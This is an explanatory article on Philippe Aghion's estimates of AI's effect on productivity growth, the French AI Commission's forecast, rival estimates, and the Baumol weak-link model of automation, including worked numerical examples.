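# Philippe Aghion on AI and economic growth: his estimates and the Baumol bottleneck argument

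## What does Aghion claim AI will do to growth?

Philippe Aghion expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by about one percentage point for roughly a decade. He thinks the gain could be larger and last longer if AI also speeds up research. Aghion, a French economist, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining long-run growth by creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms drive out old ones.

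Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and economists read it as a measure of how well a country uses both. If a bakery buys a second oven and the same staff bake more bread in a day, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the staff now have more equipment. If the staff find a better way to share one oven, both rise. AI could raise productivity in either way, so forecasts for labour productivity and TFP can differ without contradicting each other.

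Changes in a growth rate are measured in percentage points. An economy that goes from growing 1% a year to growing 2% has gained one point, even though its growth rate has doubled. An extra point of growth each year compounds, so after ten years output is about 10.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

If AI's effect on growth is transitory, growth returns to its old rate after the decade, once AI has spread through the economy, and output stays about 10.5% higher than it would have been without AI. If the effect is permanent, growth stays higher and the gap widens to 22% after twenty years and 64% after fifty. Aghion's forecast of one extra percentage point of growth a year is for a transitory effect. He thinks AI could have a permanent effect as well, but he has not estimated its size.

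Aghion's position rests on three documents. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), a mainly theoretical paper he wrote with the American economists Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, explains how a few tasks that resist automation can hold back a whole economy. His forecast appeared in March 2024 in *AI*, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report to the French government. In June 2024, Aghion and Simon Bunel, a Banque de France economist who had been one of the Commission's rapporteurs, restated the forecast for economists in *AI and Growth* and added a second method, which gave a median of 0.68 points a year.

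### The Commission's forecast

The French government set up the Commission in September 2023. Aghion chaired it with Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, and its fifteen members included Yann Le Cun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. The members broadly approved the report by majority consensus, so the growth figures are the Commission's and not Aghion's alone, though he has defended them in public since.

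The Commission wrote in its executive summary that France's annual growth "could double" as AI automates certain tasks. After ten years, GDP would be between €250 billion and €420 billion higher, which the members compared to adding a second industrial sector. For this estimate, they assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth either by 0.8 points, as computers did in the United States around 2000, or by 1.3 points, as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s.

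Neither the summary nor the section on growth gives the GDP behind the euro figures, but a GDP of €3 trillion reproduces both ends of the range almost exactly.

| Extra growth, points a year | Extra output after ten years | On a GDP of €3 trillion | French growth, from a baseline of 1.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.3% | €249 billion | 2.15% (1.6 times the baseline) |
| 1.0 | 10.5% | €314 billion | 2.35% (1.7 times) |
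| 1.3 | 13.8% | €414 billion | 2.65% (almost 2 times) |

French GDP was about €2.8 trillion in 2023, and growth of 1.35% a year would take it to about €3.2 trillion by 2034. The €3 trillion figure lies between the two, so the euro figures are, if anything, slightly low for the growth rates assumed.

"Could double" is a fair description of the top of the range but misleading for the middle. The Commission used a medium-term growth rate of 1.35% for France. Growth comes close to twice that only in the electricity case, and rises by about 60% in the computer case. Either case would, however, more than double productivity growth, which the Commission put at a trend rate of 0.5% a year for France. The Commission's section on growth also refers to gains of €500 billion by 2034 "presented above", although the only range given before that is €250 to €420 billion.

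To get from extra productivity to extra GDP, the Commission also explicitly assumed that people would keep working as much as before. If firms instead used AI to produce the same output with fewer staff, productivity would rise but GDP would not. The Commission offered some evidence for this assumption. Its researchers used a survey by Insee, the French statistics office, to compare 321 firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. The two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, and employment then grew more at the firms that adopted AI. However, firms that used AI for marketing or administration cut middle-level administrative and commercial jobs. The Commission acknowledged two weaknesses in this evidence. A firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers, and therefore jobs, from its competitors, and the survey covers a period before generative AI, the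 kind that produces text, images and code.

According to the Commission, all of these gains are temporary. Once every part of the economy has adopted AI, growth returns to its earlier rate from a higher level of output.

The possible lasting gain comes from research. If AI helps people find new ideas, and each new idea makes others easier to find, the growth rate could stay higher. The Commission's examples were AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, and GNoME, the same company's system, which proposed 2.2 million new materials. As a historical parallel, it cited the seventeenth century, when calculus opened up physics and better lenses revealed microbes. But somebody still has to make and test each of the proposed materials, and the Commission's members called the size of the effect "impossible to quantify". The French Treasury's economics directorate,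 DG Trésor, cited the report and likewise said that AI differs from earlier waves of innovation because it can help produce ideas.

### The conditions

The Commission did not expect any of this to happen by itself. Although France and the United States both had access to digital technology, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France between 2001 and 2022. Alongside its forecast, the Commission therefore proposed a programme costing €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or about 0.3% of public spending. Some of the money would fund training, including public awareness campaigns, specialised degrees and retraining for people whose jobs change. Some would go on computing power, where the members wanted a joint European order, public guarantees for new computing centres and a tax credit for firms that train models in France. They also asked for easier access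 to data, a €10 billion investment fund and a tougher competition policy.

Aghion defended the cost before members of both houses of parliament on 26 March 2024. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), he said that France had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years and was investing a third as much in AI, relative to GDP, as the United States. The state would put only €3 billion into the investment fund, and private companies would supply the other €7 billion. He considered the programme an investment that would produce the growth to pay down public debt later.

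The €25 billion in total public spending is small next to the forecast gain of at least €250 billion a year by 2034, but the forecast doesn't estimate how much of that gain France would lose by spending half as much, or nothing. It has no term for public spending and is based on how electricity and computers affected growth elsewhere.

### Dominant firms

Competition policy is the condition closest to Aghion's own research, and his worry about it comes from the American computer boom. Productivity growth in the United States rose between about 1995 and 2005 and then fell back, even though smartphones and social networks had yet to arrive or were just starting to spread. Some economists think official statistics miss much of the digital gain, and others think the later inventions mostly improved entertainment. The Commission preferred a third explanation, which Aghion had developed with Antonin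 Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li in a 2023 paper, *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*.

In their model, digital technology makes it cheaper for one company to run many lines of business. The most efficient companies expand into new markets, and productivity jumps as they replace weaker ones. After that, anyone with a new product is likely to face a very efficient rival and can expect less profit from beating it, so fewer firms innovate and growth slows. The Commission blamed the American case on lax competition policy, which let Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft grow until they controlled entire sectors.

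Aghion presented some of the evidence in a 2025 talk, which INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* summarises. The rate of new firm creation in the US fell sharply after 2000, while the average mark-up, the margin of price over cost, rose. The average rose because firms with high mark-ups had taken a larger share of the market, as the model predicts. Most firms had not raised their own mark-ups.

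He argues that the problem could arrive sooner with AI. The computer boom had its good decade before the giants were fully established, but this time they are dominant from the start and can discourage newcomers immediately. He is most concerned about data and computing power, the early stages of production. In 2024 the Commission reported that one American company had 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, and that three American companies took 80% of the increase in French spending on cloud services. It recommended extending the European Union's Digital Markets Act to the whole AI supply chain, supporting open-source models, and having regulators consider who could enter a market in the future as well as who holds it now. Aghion himself cautions that heavy regulation tends to hurt start-ups more than large firms.

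The productivity figures that Aghion and Bunel use give the argument some support. American labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year before the boom, 2.2% during it and 1.0% afterwards, from 2008 to 2017. If the boom's effect had simply worn off, growth would have returned to about 1.4%, so something else probably held it down. The cause may not have been dominant firms, because the later period begins with the financial crisis. Aghion has also never quantified the risk. He and Bunel say that their estimate leaves out barriers to competition, so a reader who finds the argument persuasive has reason to lower the forecast, but doesn't know by how much.

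### How others received the forecast

At the March 2024 hearing, Aghion forecast that AI would raise the growth rate by around 1% a year for ten years. He told the members of parliament that the increase could be larger if research were automated, or smaller if competition were weak. Nobody disputed the figure. The Assemblée nationale's record shows that most questions were about investment, health data, schools and the French language. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator chairing the hearing, had warned at the start against people who expect "magic" growth from AI, but he was describing public fantasies, not the report. Another senator, Ghislaine Senée, came closest to a challenge when she asked whether the report's projection was compatible with limits on energy, water and rare earths. Bouverot replied that the Commission regretted not having dealt better with the environmental impact, and Aghion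 said the subject probably needed its own report.

Two French economists, Cette and Chaney (2024), were more critical. In *Intelligence artificielle*, they put the Commission's forecast at about 10% over ten years, compared it with an estimate of about 0.5% by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and recommended the greatest caution. Gilbert Cette helped build the long-run productivity data the Commission used. Cette and Chaney accept that electricity brought large gains, but point out that computers brought small or negligible ones in the great majority of advanced countries, including countries that used them heavily.

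This is a serious problem for the lower end of the range. The 0.8-point figure comes from the United States, which was the exception, and the Commission conceded that France had benefited little from digital technology. If AI did for France only what computers did, the gain could be well below 0.8 points. Cette and Chaney accept that the benefits may just be delayed, as they were with electricity, and they agree with the Commission that the state should help firms adopt and produce AI. On the size of the effect, they say only that it is probably positive and highly uncertain.

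The Commission anticipated part of this objection. Its members asked in their report whether they were being too optimistic, given how computers had turned out, and answered with the argument about dominant firms. That argument explains why the American boom ended, but not why France hardly had one. To explain the French case, they noted that sectors that produced digital technology or used it heavily accounted for almost all of the growth gap between the two countries from 1997 to 2006. On this view, France missed the gains because it built and adopted too little of the technology, and the €5 billion a year is meant to prevent a repeat. The forecast for France therefore depends partly on French policy.

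Aghion's own estimate has fallen slightly. In the 2025 talk he put the gain at about 0.7 points a year, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but he still quoted €250 to €400 billion for France. That range comes from the older estimates of 0.8 and 1.3 points and is too high for the new one. An extra 0.7 points a year for ten years comes to 7.2%, or about €217 billion on the same €3 trillion.

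## How did Aghion and Bunel arrive at about one point a year?

Aghion and Bunel used two methods. The first, the Commission's comparison with electricity and computers, gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity. In the second, they estimated how much AI could save on individual tasks and added up the savings across the economy, which gave 0.68 points for total factor productivity (TFP). In the same unit, both estimates are close to one point.

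### The parallel with electricity and computers

In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, as electricity spread through industry. The difference is 1.3 points. Aghion and Bunel skipped 1914 to 1920 because the First World War and the rebuilding after it would have distorted the figures. The 0.8 points for computers is the rise in American growth from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007.

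They used the same parallel to estimate when the gains from AI would arrive. The first electric factories kept the layout of water mills, where one long shaft turned all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Productivity rose only in the 1910s, when small motors and wiring let each machine run on its own and engineers could rearrange factories as assembly lines. Aghion and Bunel put this delay at about thirty years from the technology's invention. Machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data, gained ground on hand-written rules in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay would bring the gains in the mid-2020s.

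The thirty years are hard to defend as a general rule. In *Les vagues technologiques*, lecture slides for his course at the Collège de France, Aghion (2025) gives very different delays for the earlier waves. Almost 120 years passed between the first commercial steam engine in 1712 and a visible acceleration in British growth around 1830. For electricity, he counts from the light bulb of 1879 to the acceleration in American growth in the 1930s, and for computers from the microprocessor of 1969–1971 to the 1990s. The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. If it is 2012, when deep learning, the technique behind today's models, took off, the thirty years end in 2042.

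However, there is a good argument for a shorter delay. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) point out that a new technology adds little to national growth while the industry that makes it is tiny. Steam engines reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, so better software could affect national growth much sooner.

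The size of the effect is a bigger problem than its timing, because Aghion and Bunel credit the entire acceleration in each case to one technology. This may be reasonable for American computers. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that digital technology contributed 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth during the boom. Digital technology was already contributing to growth before the boom, so a rise of 0.8 points is plausible.

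The European case is weaker. In his own slides, Aghion dates the general spread of electricity outside the United States to after the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with a European electricity wave in 1921–1932. If that dating is right, something other than electricity caused much of the 1.3 points, and continued recovery from the First World War is an obvious candidate.

Aghion and Bunel also used only two cases, each from a region where growth had clearly accelerated. Computers added much less to growth in Europe, as Cette and Chaney objected. Including steam would probably have lowered the range too, since its contribution stayed modest for decades.

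### Adding up the tasks

For their second method, Aghion and Bunel borrowed a formula from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu starts from Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of an activity raises total productivity by the percentage saved times the activity's share of GDP. For example, if AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP, total productivity rises by 1%. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes.

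The formula multiplies four terms:

*TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI is profitable × labour costs saved in those tasks × labour's share of the value they produce*

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up, whether or not doing so would be profitable. The last term is included because AI in this model reduces only labour costs. Acemoglu put that term at 0.57, and Aghion and Bunel kept his figure for lack of a better one but changed the other three.

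| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel: baseline | Baseline divided by Acemoglu's figure | Aghion and Bunel: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 18.5–68% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 27–40% |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 | 0.7–12.4% |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 | 0.07–1.24 |

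Aghion and Bunel's "median estimate" of 0.68 points a year is a baseline they chose. It isn't a statistical median, because they had no set of estimates to take the middle of. The baseline uses the highest value they considered for cost savings and a value near the top of the range for exposure. Using the midpoint of every range would have given 0.43 points a year.

### Jobs or tasks?

Exposure explains more of the gap with Acemoglu's estimate than either of the other terms. His 19.9% comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task in an occupation takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who looked at the abilities that occupations require. Aghion and Bunel treated the 60% as a share of tasks and assumed that the share of GDP would be similar.

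It is probably a share of jobs. Bunel (2025) labels the same range, 18.5% to 68%, as the exposure of employment in *La productivité*, the slides for a talk in February 2025. An accountant may count as exposed because AI can check ledgers and draft letters, even if it can't meet clients or take responsibility for the accounts. Counting the whole job then overstates what AI can do. If half the tasks in exposed jobs were themselves exposed, the 60% would become 30% and the estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.34 points a year.

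Acemoglu's figure looks too low for a different reason. Eloundou's team rated what the language models of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software built around them, and models have improved a lot since. Even using those ratings, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumed average exposure of about 35%, according to Bontadini and colleagues. Putting 35% into Aghion and Bunel's baseline gives 0.40 points a year.

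In *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?* (Aghion and Johnson, 2026), Aghion told Simon Johnson, an MIT economist, that his disagreement with Acemoglu was "empirical, not conceptual". That is true of the formula, which both sides use. But their estimates of exposure differ threefold, largely because they define exposure differently, and more data won't settle that unless they first agree on a definition.

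### How much AI saves, and where it pays

For labour savings, Aghion and Bunel averaged three studies, which found gains of about 25% for customer-service staff, 40% for analysts and 56% for programmers. Acemoglu left out the programmers because the task in that experiment was very narrow. His estimate of 27% is the midpoint between the analysts' 40% and the 14% that customer-service staff gained in their first month with an AI assistant. The OECD's economists used 30% because they worried that experiments may favour tasks that suit AI. Using their figure would lower Aghion and Bunel's baseline to 0.51 points.

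The profitable share is based on a study of computer vision, the automatic analysis of images, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They found that at current costs, using AI would be profitable for American firms in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. The share grows as AI gets cheaper, reaching about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year and about 80% if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel took the 22% from an estimate of how fast computing power was getting cheaper.

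Newer figures make a 22% annual fall in costs look very cautious. At that rate, costs take a decade to fall 12-fold. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

The 22% is the fall in the price of a fixed amount of computation on graphics processors. Epoch's figure is the fall in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which also drops when developers find ways to reach that score with less computation. Epoch's measure is closer to what a firm pays for, but a firm also has to connect the model to its own systems, train its staff and check the output, and those costs fall much more slowly. Haskel (2026), in *Our AI work*, reports a third measure, the price of AI services including hardware, software and data,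 which has fallen by 30% after adjusting for quality. If that is an annual rate, it is far closer to Aghion and Bunel's assumption than to Epoch's figure.

In this formula, lower AI prices can also raise the estimate only so far. If AI were cost-effective in 80% of exposed tasks, the baseline would rise to 1.09 points a year. If it were cost-effective in all of them, the result would be 1.37 points, about twice the original. A larger effect would require AI that can do more kinds of tasks or save more on each.

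### Converting TFP into labour productivity

When TFP rises, labour productivity usually rises by more. Firms that get more out of their equipment find it worthwhile to buy more of it, and workers with more equipment produce more. In *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD analysis, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity figures are about 1.5 times the TFP figures.

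At that ratio, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP growth a year equal about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth, in the middle of their historical range. Aghion's euro figures for France, which are too high for 0.7 points a year, are plausible at 1.0.

The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right. The task method's full range, in labour productivity terms, is 0.1 to almost 1.9 points a year, so it would have overlapped with nearly any historical figure. Aghion and Bunel had also seen the Commission's historical estimate before they chose their baseline, and they noted that the results were of the same order of magnitude.

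### Other estimates

The OECD's economists use much the same inputs as Aghion and Bunel, but work industry by industry and add a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI. Aghion and Bunel include no such forecast, so they in effect assume that AI will be in use within ten years wherever it is profitable.

Filippucci and colleagues based their 2025 forecasts on how quickly earlier technologies spread, with electricity as the slow case, computers and the internet as the middle one, and mobile phones as the fast one. They expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. If the French range replaced the 50% in Aghion and Bunel's baseline, France would gain between 0.2 and 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, so their baseline estimate would be the best case for France.

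Bontadini and colleagues, who include the economists Carol Corrado and Jonathan Haskel, divide the economy into two parts instead of counting tasks. One part produces knowledge, such as software, research and designs, and the other uses it to make everything else. AI makes the first part more productive and gives the second more and better software to work with. The team then projects the long-run gain from recent trends in investment and productivity.

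| Estimate | Economy | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | Advanced economies | about 1.0 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | United States | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | United States and Britain | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | United States | up to 1.0 |
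| Bontadini and colleagues | Europe | about 0.3 |

One point a year is therefore a fairly ordinary forecast for the United States, though towards the optimistic end. The OECD's estimates have also been rising. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) put the American gain at up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, above Aghion and Bunel's baseline. One point is much harder to support for Europe, which has fewer of the industries that gain most from AI and whose firms have been slower to invest in software. Aghion has made his most specific promises about France, where the other estimates support him least.

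### The gain from new ideas

In 2024, Aghion and Bunel left AI's effect on research out of their estimate, and in February 2025 Bunel still described it as very difficult to quantify. Aghion began giving figures in 2026. In the conversation with Johnson, published on 10 June, he said his group in Paris had not fully quantified the effect but believed it could add at least 0.2 points a year. Two days later, at an investment forum, he spoke of 0.3 to 0.4 points "forever" (Lin, *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring*, 2026). In Barcelona on 16 June, he gave 0.3 points a year, continuing after the first decade (Ara, *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage*, 2026). By 10 September, in a video speech to a conference in Shanghai, his figure was at least 0.4 (Caixin, *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion*, 2026). Adding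 0.4 to the 0.68 from ordinary tasks gives 1.08 points a year.

None of these accounts explains how he derived the figure or why the minimum doubled between June and September. His Nobel lecture slides from December 2025, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, mention AI's "considerable growth" potential but don't quantify it. Until a derivation is available, the 0.4 is best treated as an informed guess.

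Because a permanent gain in annual growth compounds, an extra 0.2 points a year raises output by about 10% after fifty years, and an extra 0.4 points raises it by 22%. At 0.4 points, the gain from ideas exceeds the entire ten-year gain from ordinary tasks after about 17 years.

"About one point" also means something different in the new total. In 2024, it referred to labour productivity, with 0.68 points of TFP corresponding to roughly one point. If the gain from ideas is also TFP, as adding the two together implies, the new total of 1.08 points corresponds to about 1.6 points of labour productivity. Aghion's forecast has therefore grown by more than half, although the headline figure is still about one point.

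Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity*, had earlier called the 0.68 estimate a lower bound because it leaves out ideas. That goes too far, because their range extends down to 0.07 and the estimate also leaves out weak competition, which would reduce the gain.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) doubt that the gain from ordinary tasks has to be temporary. They agree that many innovations stop adding to growth once everyone has adopted them, but they make an exception for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and lead to further inventions in the industries that use them. If AI behaves like that, growth may not fall back after ten years, even without automated research. They still consider generative AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain.

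### Productivity growth so far

American productivity growth has risen by about as much as Aghion predicted. In the official series for businesses outside farming, output per hour grew by about 1% a year in the 2010s and by an average of 2.2% a year between late 2022 and early 2026. The whole increase can't be attributed to AI, because the pandemic disrupted employment and output, and a national total can't separate the effect of AI from that of new firms, changes in the workforce or other technology.

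Bontadini and colleagues claim that AI's effect is visible in American productivity statistics. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and they attribute half of the increase to making and using software. But software includes much that has nothing to do with AI, and most of the later period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their result is therefore better evidence that software can raise national productivity than that generative AI has already done so.

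Spending on AI also makes growth harder to interpret, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models inside ever help anyone work faster. INSEE (2026) put the contribution of computer equipment and software to American growth at 0.6 points in 2025, up from 0.1 in 2023 and 0.2 in 2024. A new data centre can also raise labour productivity, because it adds to the capital behind each worker. TFP is the better guide to whether AI is making the economy more efficient, but it also fluctuates from year to year for other reasons.

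When Bontadini and colleagues wrote in 2025, they had too little post-pandemic data to judge Europe's recent performance. Comparing industries would be more informative than looking at national totals on either continent. The OECD's economists count 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, software and professional services as exposed to AI, against 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. If AI is behind the acceleration, productivity should be rising fastest in the more exposed industries, especially at the firms that use AI most.

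## Why might growth stay limited when machines do almost everything?

When an activity becomes much cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Further progress in that activity then adds less to overall growth, which depends increasingly on whatever is still expensive. The American economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Fifty years later, Aghion and his two co-authors used it to explain how growth could stay modest even if machines did nearly every task.

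Farming is an example. In 1900, 41% of American workers and about 22 million animals worked on farms (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). By 1970 tractors had essentially replaced the animals, and by 2000 only 1.9% of workers were in agriculture. Farm productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1948 and 1999, faster than the 1.3% in manufacturing. But people don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so farming shrank as a share of the economy. It fell from 17.4% of American GDP in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018 (Pardey and Alston, 2021, *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*).

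By Hulten's theorem, a 10% rise in farm productivity would have raised total productivity by about 1.7% in 1910, but would raise it by less than 0.1% today. Agriculture, food and related industries make up 5.5% of American GDP, according to USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, but farms contribute only 0.8 points of that. The rest comes from businesses such as food factories, shops and restaurants.

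Cheaper food only partly explains why farming's share of the economy has shrunk. People also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if prices stay the same, so farming illustrates Baumol's argument but doesn't prove it.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, took his examples from manufacturing, teaching and live music. Somebody buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing the hours. But the work is itself the product in a concert, where a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour. Neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to reduce that.

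Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. Output per hour grows steadily in one and stays constant in the other, but their wages rise together because workers can move between them. Factories can pay the higher wages out of higher output, but orchestras can't, so a concert keeps getting more expensive relative to an air conditioner. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, they buy fewer and fewer concerts for each air conditioner. If they keep buying the same mix of goods, workers have to move into the stagnant sector, and the economy's growth rate falls towards zero. Suppose, in this second case, that productivity grows by 2% a year in the other sector and half of all workers start in each. Growth starts at 1% a year and falls to about 0.5% after fifty years and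 0.2% after a century, when 88% of workers are in the stagnant sector.

The American record lies between these two cases. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that prices in stagnant industries rose relative to others and their output fell behind, so buyers did not keep buying the same mix. But these industries still made up a growing share of the economy in the second half of the twentieth century, which lowered overall productivity growth.

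### From Baumol to automation

Baumol assumed that some activities improve and others don't. To study AI, economists also need to explain what happens when machines take over activities that people used to do. The economist Joseph Zeira had published a simple model of this in 1998, in which people perform each task until a machine can do it. Total output is then

*Y = A K^α L^(1−α)*

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α measures how important the automated tasks are, and it also equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital.

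In this model, output per worker grows in the long run at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). The division by (1 − α) captures how better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in more machines, and those machines raise output again. If A grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% when α is one third, by 2% when it is one half and by 10% when it is 0.9. More automation should therefore raise both growth and capital's share of income.

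This doesn't fit the twentieth century, when machines took over a vast amount of work, yet American growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable for most of the century. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore looked for a version of the model that fits the record. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already suggested one solution, that the economy may create new tasks for people as quickly as machines take over old ones.

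Aghion and colleagues changed the elasticity of substitution instead. This measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. In Zeira's model it is exactly one, which means that spending on each task stays a fixed share of the total however cheap the task becomes. In such an economy farming would never have shrunk. With an elasticity below one, every task is essential, and a task that becomes cheap loses its share of spending, as farming did. The production function becomes

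*Y = A[β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0*

Y, A, K and L mean the same as before. β is the share of tasks that machines perform, and people perform the remaining 1 − β. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below one whenever ρ is negative. The β terms appear because the model divides capital evenly among the automated tasks, so each gets K/β, and labour evenly among the others, so each gets L/(1 − β).

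### A worked example

If ρ is −1, the elasticity is 0.5. With A and L both equal to 1, the formula simplifies to

*Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²]*

When machines do half the tasks and K is 1, each term in the brackets is 0.25 and output is 2. As capital grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change, so output can never exceed 1/0.25, or 4. When machines do 90% of tasks, the second term is only 0.01 and the ceiling is 100.

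| Share of tasks automated | Output if K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11.0 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10.2 | 101 | 10,000 |

The top row shows why Aghion and colleagues describe human tasks as weak links. Once there is plenty of capital, adding more is almost useless unless machines can also do new tasks. The American record fits this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that the United States would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. The figure is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

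The last column supports a much more optimistic conclusion, that an economy with a few remaining bottlenecks can be enormously richer than today's. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises the ceiling 25-fold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it another hundredfold. Cutting the tasks left to people to a tenth of their previous number lets the same workforce put ten times as much labour into each. Abundant output from the automated tasks also partly makes up for the scarcity of the others, which multiplies the ceiling by ten again. But most of the increase comes late, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

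The first column shows that automation can reduce output if there is too little capital. With K at 1, spreading capital over 90% of tasks leaves little for each. Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. Aghion and colleagues assume that this condition holds, since firms would otherwise have no reason to use the machines.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity. With 90% of tasks automated, it is about 27 at an elasticity of 0.3, 100 at 0.5 and 100,000 at 0.8. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate.

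### The race between automation and falling prices

In this model, capital's share of income equals the automated tasks' share of GDP. Automating more tasks raises that share, but accumulating more capital lowers it, because the automated tasks' output becomes cheaper and people don't buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price.

In the worked example, capital's share starts at 50% when machines do half the tasks and the capital stock, K, is 1. If capital grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the share falls to 9%. If machines then do 90% of tasks, it rises to 89%, and another tenfold increase in capital lowers it to 45%. Whether capital's share rises or falls over time depends on which is faster, automation or capital growth.

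Computers are an example of falling prices outweighing growing use. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, according to Jones and Tonetti, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as economists would expect if the elasticity were below one.

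In this model, automation works as if each worker had become more productive and the stock of capital had shrunk, even though one might expect it to make capital more productive. This is because the same workers now concentrate on fewer tasks, while the same capital is spread over more of them.

### Steady growth with almost complete automation

Aghion and colleagues then simulated an economy over 500 years. Machines do nothing at first, and each year they take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still perform, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth nevertheless settles near 2% a year. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third, so workers still earn about two thirds of national income even when they do almost none of the tasks.

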